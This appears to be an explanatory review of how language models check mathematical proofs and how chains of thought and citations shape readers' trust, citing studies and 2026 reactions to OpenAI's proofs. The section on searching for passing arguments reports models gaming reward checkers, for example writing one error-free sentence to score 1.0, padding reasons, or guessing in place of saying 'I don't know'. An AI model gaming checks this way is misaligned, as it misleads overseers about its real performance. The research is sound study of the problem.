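For Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve 80 recent olympiad problems, most of which required a proof. Mathematicians labelled all 1,860 steps in 200 of the solutions, which took more than 500 hours. They marked a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked enough justification or relied on an earlier mistake.

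In another test, checkers labelled every step. Pandit and colleagues report two different averages of each checker's accuracy on right and on wrong steps, and the error rates below follow from them:

| Checker | Right steps rejected | Wrong steps accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3% | 56% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2% | 86% |

GPT-5 did best, averaging 13% across the two rates. The weaker checkers failed mainly by accepting almost everything. One accepted a general claim that the solver had proved for only one input.

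More reasoning helped. When OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B reasoned at length before labelling the steps, its score rose from 61.5 to 74.6.

### Grading whole proofs

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison with experts. In it, 48 experts graded more than 1,300 machine-written proofs of university-level theorems, and seven models graded the same proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro accepted 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed, and Llama 4 Maverick accepted 74.8%. Some of the failed proofs were mostly right but had a serious gap.

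DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of the proofs and the experts passed 67.7%, but these rates were close only because the model's errors partly cancelled out. It rejected 12.3% of the good proofs and accepted 39.6% of the flawed ones. In 1,000 proofs, it would accept 594 of the 677 good ones and 128 of the 323 flawed ones. A proof it accepted would therefore have an 82% chance of being good, compared with 68% before the check.

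A stricter, more specific rubric did not help GPT-5.2 Pro. Its grades had a correlation of 0.69 with the experts' grades under a general rubric and 0.67 under the stricter one. Wording may matter more for other graders, since *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) reports large differences between prompts.

Other studies are more favourable to automatic graders. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) concludes that language models can judge proofs as well as people do, although the human accuracy figure came from a different set of proofs. After training on human verdicts, a model with only 8 billion parameters matched a majority vote of Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgements on 292 proofs.

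Experts also disagree with one another, which limits how well any grader can match them. On graduate-level graph theory proofs, *GTBench* (2026) reports chance-corrected agreement of 0.48–0.64 between a model and three experts, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement within two pairs of these experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.77.

Models can grade students too strictly. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), a model and graduate teaching assistants agreed on the quality of 67% of solutions, while graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed on 87%. The model often found a real mistake but penalized it more heavily than the assistants did, and it marked students down for skipping steps the course did not require. Models may grade machine-written proofs more leniently because those proofs look complete.

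Sun tried to make a proof grader stricter by having it fill in the details of each step. For every step, an agent writes a longer derivation and lists the earlier statements, outside theorems and routine rules that the derivation needs. The agent marks a step as verified only if it can support each outside theorem with a proof or a precise source, and it accepts the whole proof only if it has verified every step.

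The test used 21 proofs from the First Proof challenge that experts had already judged. The figures are averages over three runs:

| Method | Valid proofs rejected (of 11) | Invalid proofs accepted (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 3.67 | 2 |
| Codex 5.4, sentence by sentence | 2 | 1 |
| Codex 5.4, with Sun's method | 3 | 0 |

Sun's method accepted no invalid proofs, but it judged no more proofs correctly than the sentence-by-sentence check did. It rejected two valid proofs because they divide by numbers that could be zero under the stated assumptions, although experts in the field take for granted that these numbers are nonzero.

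The test included only ten invalid proofs, so the true rate of accepting invalid proofs could be as high as 31%. The proofs were also public, so models may have been trained on discussions of them. Sun suspects this is why Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when told only to find flaws.

### What a second checker adds

Suppose that 30% of a model's proofs are right, and that a checker accepts 95% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. A second checker has the same error rates. How much it helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first, as these counts for 1,000 proofs show:

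| Proofs that pass | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| One checker | 285 | 70 | 80% |
| Two independent checkers | 271 | 7 | 97% |
| Two checkers, the second of which also accepts half the wrong proofs that passed the first | 271 | 35 | 89% |
| Two checkers that make the same mistakes | 285 | 70 | 80% |

In practice, different checkers make some of the same mistakes. In Sun's test, all three simpler methods repeatedly accepted the same flawed proof, which Google DeepMind's Aletheia had written for the seventh problem. Pandit and colleagues found that a majority vote among up to 16 quick judgements by one model was hardly better than a single judgement. The 64 checks in DeepSeekMath-V2 also came from one model, so passing all of them is weaker evidence than 64 independent approvals.

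*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that accepting a proof only when every automated judge approves makes acceptances more reliable, while a majority vote accepts more of the correct proofs. The best cheap judges agreed with human pass-or-fail verdicts as well as leading models did, at 1–10% of the cost, so using several is affordable.

The evidence is mixed on whether models are worst at finding their own mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in those of GPT-5 or Claude. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's errors may have been harder to spot.

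### Searching for an argument that passes

Even a checker with a 1% false-acceptance rate has a 63% chance of accepting at least one of 100 independent wrong proofs. When the model can't solve the problem, every proof the checker accepts is wrong.

Suppose a model writes proofs for 100 problems. On 30 of them, half its proofs are right, and on the other 70 all its proofs are wrong. A checker accepts 95% of right proofs and 1% of wrong ones. If the model makes one attempt at each problem, about 94% of the accepted proofs are right. If it makes up to 100 attempts at each and stops at the first accepted proof, it ends up with about 30 right proofs and 45 wrong ones, so only 40% are right. The share falls because the same checker has many more wrong proofs to check, and so more chances to accept one.

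Training a model on the checker's verdicts has a similar effect. The model produces many arguments, and training makes the accepted ones more probable. If a style or trick leads the checker to accept wrong arguments, training reinforces it along with good reasoning, even if the model has no intention to deceive. DeepSeek-AI avoided learned judges for this reason when it trained R1-Zero.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on competition problems, using only a process reward model's score as the reward. With one such reward model, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, the average score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but the share of right answers never exceeded 4%. The trained model had learned to write elaborate but flawed solutions.

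Training raised the model's average score on new problems from 0.246 to 0.641. To find out how much of this gain came from style, researchers reworded the solutions without changing the mathematics. The trained model's score fell to 0.472, so about 43% of the gain depended on wording.

A second checker, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, gave each solution the score of its worst step. The model learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mistake, so the score reached 1.0 while accuracy fell to zero. The model solved almost none of the problems at any stage of either run, so the experiment shows that scores can rise without better reasoning, but it doesn't show a good solver getting worse.

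How much a flawed checker harms training depends on the kind of mistake it makes. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a model to explain decisions made by access-control rules, a task where software can calculate exactly which reasons mattered. One flawed checker did not penalize irrelevant reasons. The model learned to cite about eight reasons where three were enough, and its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667 while the checker gave it 0.940. Random checker errors only weakened the training. A language model judge did no harm in this experiment, probably because it still ranked better explanations above worse ones.

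Training with a lenient judge can also lead a model to guess. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes training models on factual questions with a reward of 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know". One judge accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong. Answering therefore earned a higher reward on average than saying "I don't know", and the models learned to answer every question.

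Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that if training uses only a checker's verdicts, the checker's records look the same whether all the accepted answers are right or some are wrong. To tell the difference, developers need outside information, such as an audit in which experts judge a sample of accepted answers. In one of the paper's experiments, a language model's reward rose while its correctness fell, and a correction based on such audits reversed the trend.

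Another remedy is to rely less on the step checker. *VeriGate* (2026) describes a method that uses step scores only when checking the final answers gives the model nothing to learn from. The method made the model much less likely to exploit the step checker, but it requires problems with known answers.

### Whether checking is easier than proving

Defenders of automatic checking reply that checking an argument is easier than finding one. This is clearly true of some tasks. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051 with one multiplication. It is also true of Lean proofs, because they contain enough detail for Lean's kernel to check them.

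The evidence is weaker for ordinary-language proofs. Pandit and colleagues had three models check their own solutions, and on most problems the share of steps a model labelled correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly. A checker can match the second share without catching any errors, because if 60% of the steps are right, accepting every step labels 60% of them correctly. The result therefore shows only that the models usually rejected more wrong steps than right ones. The better checkers also tended to be the better solvers, so a checker may need considerable mathematical ability, even if it needs less than the prover.

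Automatic checkers catch errors most easily when the error is visible in the step itself, as in a faulty calculation. Errors are harder to catch when the proof leaves something out. In one Hard2Verify solution, the solver considered only odd values of a number when it also had to consider even ones. The checker accepted the step because catching the error required identifying the missing case. Errors are also harder to catch in unfamiliar mathematics. According to Sun, the flawed proofs that the simpler methods wrongly accepted made false claims about mathematics unfamiliar to the models, in a form that looked rigorous.

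A checker's report of an error is often easier to verify than its report of no errors. Shao and colleagues found that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one, and Sun's agent may mark a step as flawed only if it can show a specific error. A reader can quickly confirm that *x* = −3 refutes the step from *x*² = 9 to *x* = 3, but a report of no errors gives the reader nothing comparable to check.

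## How shown reasoning and citations affect readers' trust

Most people who use a language model have no program that can check its answers. They see an answer with some steps or links and have to decide whether to believe it. Researchers call reliance appropriate when readers accept a model's right answers and reject its wrong ones. More trust isn't an improvement in itself, because readers may trust wrong answers more as well as right ones.

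These invented counts show the difference for readers who see 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones:

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 50 | 55% | 55% |
| Persuasive explanation | 75 | 65 | 70% | 55% |
| Informative explanation | 75 | 35 | 55% | 70% |

The persuasive explanation raises average trust from 55% to 70%, but readers are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because they accept 15 more of each. The informative explanation doesn't change average trust, but it makes readers' judgements much more accurate. The persuasive explanation would therefore score higher in a survey that measured only trust.

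### Reading a model's steps

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested what happens when people see a reasoning model's chain of thought. The participants were high school graduates, who knew some science but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each saw eight problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek-R1. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly. There were 25 people in each of five groups:

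| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| R1's chain of thought | 75% | 54% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66% | 51% |
| Argument for the answer, written afterwards | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

In the table, the chain of thought raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. It helped people recognize right answers, but they still accepted more than half of the wrong ones. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. The table therefore doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that chains of thought increase acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgements, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

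Participants also said whether the chain of thought had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They accepted 87% of the answers when they said it had and 36% when they said it hadn't. But whether they found it helpful was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. The reported figures imply that they found it helpful for about 62% of the right answers and 51% of the wrong ones. That is a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, which should raise a reader's trust in an answer from 50% to only 55%.

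People rated the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time and the chain of thought 57% of the time. But a different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the argument after R1 had answered, so the argument played no part in R1's answer. This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's point that readers can't judge how faithful an explanation is by how convincing it seems.

Longer explanations can raise readers' confidence in an answer without helping them judge whether it is right. In Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, 301 people read explanations by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers then calculated how often a right answer received a higher estimate than a wrong one, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing. The rate was 59–60% for people reading the models' ordinary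 explanations and 75–78% for the models' internal probabilities. The internal probabilities therefore contained information about the answers' reliability that the explanations didn't convey.

The researchers then varied the length of the explanations. People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". But they were no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones with the long explanations (54%) than with only the phrase (57%).

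Readers also notice some faults more easily than others. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people a picture of a social situation, a model's moral judgement of it and the reasoning behind the judgement. The researchers had put errors into some of the reasoning. People reported an error in 69% of the arguments with a contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail and 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 16% of the sound arguments. Automatic checkers have similar trouble with missing steps.

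Confident wording, such as "it is evident that", lowered people's odds of reporting an error by about 40% but didn't change how much they said they trusted the model. Reported trust correlated mostly with whether people agreed with the model's verdict. This correlation may be stronger for moral questions than for scientific ones, because readers usually have an opinion on a moral question before they see the reasoning.

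### Links that few readers open

Citations can raise trust even when readers can't use them to check the answer. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI-written search answers to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. The questions included how often adults need vaccines and whether gun control reduces crime. Reference links made people trust the answers more and made them more willing to share them. The increase was just as large when the links were broken or invented as when they were valid, and it was larger among people with less education.

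In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. The average rating was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one citation and 8.17 with five. Some participants received random citations taken from answers to other people's questions. After adjustment for age, education and other traits, valid citations raised the rating by about 0.4 points and random ones by only about 0.1.

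It isn't clear why random citations had less effect. Participants saw only a number in brackets unless they moved the mouse over it, which they did for 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%). For the rest, valid and random citations looked the same. The groups may have contained different kinds of people, and the analysis seems to treat each person's ten ratings as independent, so all of the study's small effects are less certain than they appear. However, Li and Aral's much larger experiment also found that citations raise trust.

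Neither study measured whether people accepted more right answers than wrong ones. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, did so with 308 people, who answered eight yes-or-no questions with the help of a fictional model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The last column here averages the results for right and wrong answers:

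| Shown with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Answered correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When Theta's answers came without explanations or sources, people agreed more with its wrong answers than with its right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, as appropriate reliance requires. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the reduction in agreement with wrong answers.

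The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so the result shows the effect of good citations. It may not apply to the deep research agents that Onweller and colleagues audited, whose citations often did not support the claims.

Sources helped even though most people ignored them. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. People opened a source for about a quarter of the answers that included sources. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a source answered correctly only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. More careful people may have been more likely to open the links, which would account for part of the difference.

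### What helped readers reject wrong answers

Three of the 12 explanations that Theta gave for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, it said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations as 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. No explanation for a right answer contradicted itself, so Kim and colleagues couldn't test whether contradictions would also make people less likely to agree with right answers. Hiding a model's contradictions to make its text read better would remove one of the few warnings that ordinary readers notice.

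**Arguments for both sides.** In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who saw arguments for and against an answer accepted the fewest wrong answers. An older experiment suggests that this has a cost. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 people judge claims that other people had written to be hard to check. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, was right about 78% of the claims. These are the shares of claims that people judged correctly:

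| Shown with the claim | When ChatGPT was right | When ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |

People judged answers less accurately with a convincing but wrong explanation than with no help. Replacing ChatGPT's one-sided explanation with arguments for both sides improved their accuracy by 21 points when ChatGPT was wrong, but reduced it by 14 points when ChatGPT was right. At those rates, two-sided arguments increase the number of correct judgements only if the model is wrong more than 40% of the time. They may still be worthwhile with a more accurate model if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

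People who read the Wikipedia passages without an explanation judged claims about as accurately overall as those who read only the explanation (73% and 74%), and they were much less likely to make a mistake when ChatGPT was wrong. But they took two and a half minutes per claim instead of one. A link to the exact sentence that supports a claim might keep that benefit and take less time. Si and colleagues didn't test such links, although they highlighted keywords in the passages.

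**Expressed uncertainty.** In an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, people were less confident in model answers that began "I am not sure" than in those that began "I am sure". When the researchers looked only at cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation, since no participant used a system that always matched its wording to its confidence. People's own answers to the questions didn't improve, because knowing that an answer was doubtful didn't tell them the right one.

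In Li and Aral's experiment, coloured highlighting made people trust answers less, whether it marked high or low confidence. But the version that marked confident passages in green also marked doubtful ones in orange, so the experiment didn't test green highlighting alone.

### Proofs that experts accept but can't learn from

Mathematicians who read a proof usually want to know why the theorem is true, as well as whether it is. For example, the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². You can prove this formally by checking that the formula holds for 1, and that *n*² + (2*n* + 1) = (*n* + 1)². A picture explains it better. If a square of dots has *n* dots on each side, adding a border along two adjacent sides to make the next larger square takes 2*n* + 1 dots, so each odd number after 1 is the number of dots in one of these borders.

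A Lean proof makes it nearly certain that the formal statement is true, but it may not include an explanation a person can follow. A citation can make a claim more certain, but readers learn why it is true only if they open the source and find an explanation there. Written steps provide less certainty than a Lean proof, but they can explain why a result holds, even if the model reached its answer another way.

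OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof gave mathematicians certainty but little understanding. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University who uses AI in his own work, told NPR that the paper is "not written for humans". It doesn't indicate which parts are important, which are routine, or how one idea leads to another. James Maynard of Oxford, a Fields Medalist, wanted more from the problem than an answer, but he found it very difficult to extract any human understanding from the paper.

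Maynard was one of 25 Fields medallists who signed a statement on 11 September 2026. According to NPR, the statement criticized "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. Another signatory, Martin Hairer, is a member of OpenAI's advisory group on mathematics. The group addresses only part of the complaint, because OpenAI has ruled out giving it a say in how fast the company pursues new results.

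In Metz (2026), *OpenAI says its AI model has cracked one of Millennium math problems*, Terence Tao of UCLA compares solving a problem to lifting weights in a gym, where the benefit comes from the effort, and an AI solution to a machine that lifts the weights instead. He also compares OpenAI to a guide who finds a path to a hidden waterfall. The path has some value, but people who know it spend less time looking for other paths and miss what they might have found along the way.

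Reactions to the manuscripts that OpenAI released in October were more divided. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Deleting such emails is reasonable, since most unsolicited proofs are wrong, but it can lead an expert to reject a correct result because it is badly written. A Lean proof gives experts a reason to take such a result seriously before they can follow the argument.

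Michael Douglas of Harvard, by contrast, said that the October release began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics. One argument for welcoming such results is that a theorem is useful before anyone understands its proof. Mathematicians can use it to prove other things, stop looking for a counterexample, and look for a better proof without worrying that the statement might be false.

Explanation can also come later, as it did for OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Gómez-Serrano thinks even the Navier–Stokes paper could help the field after "some serious re-writing".

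The disagreement is therefore partly about whether anyone will do this work. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences on major results produced by AI. But a model can write hundreds of manuscripts far faster than people can read them, and Infobae reports that mathematicians expect understanding the October release could take months or years. If Tao is right that people lose interest in a problem once they have a solution, many of these proofs may never be explained.
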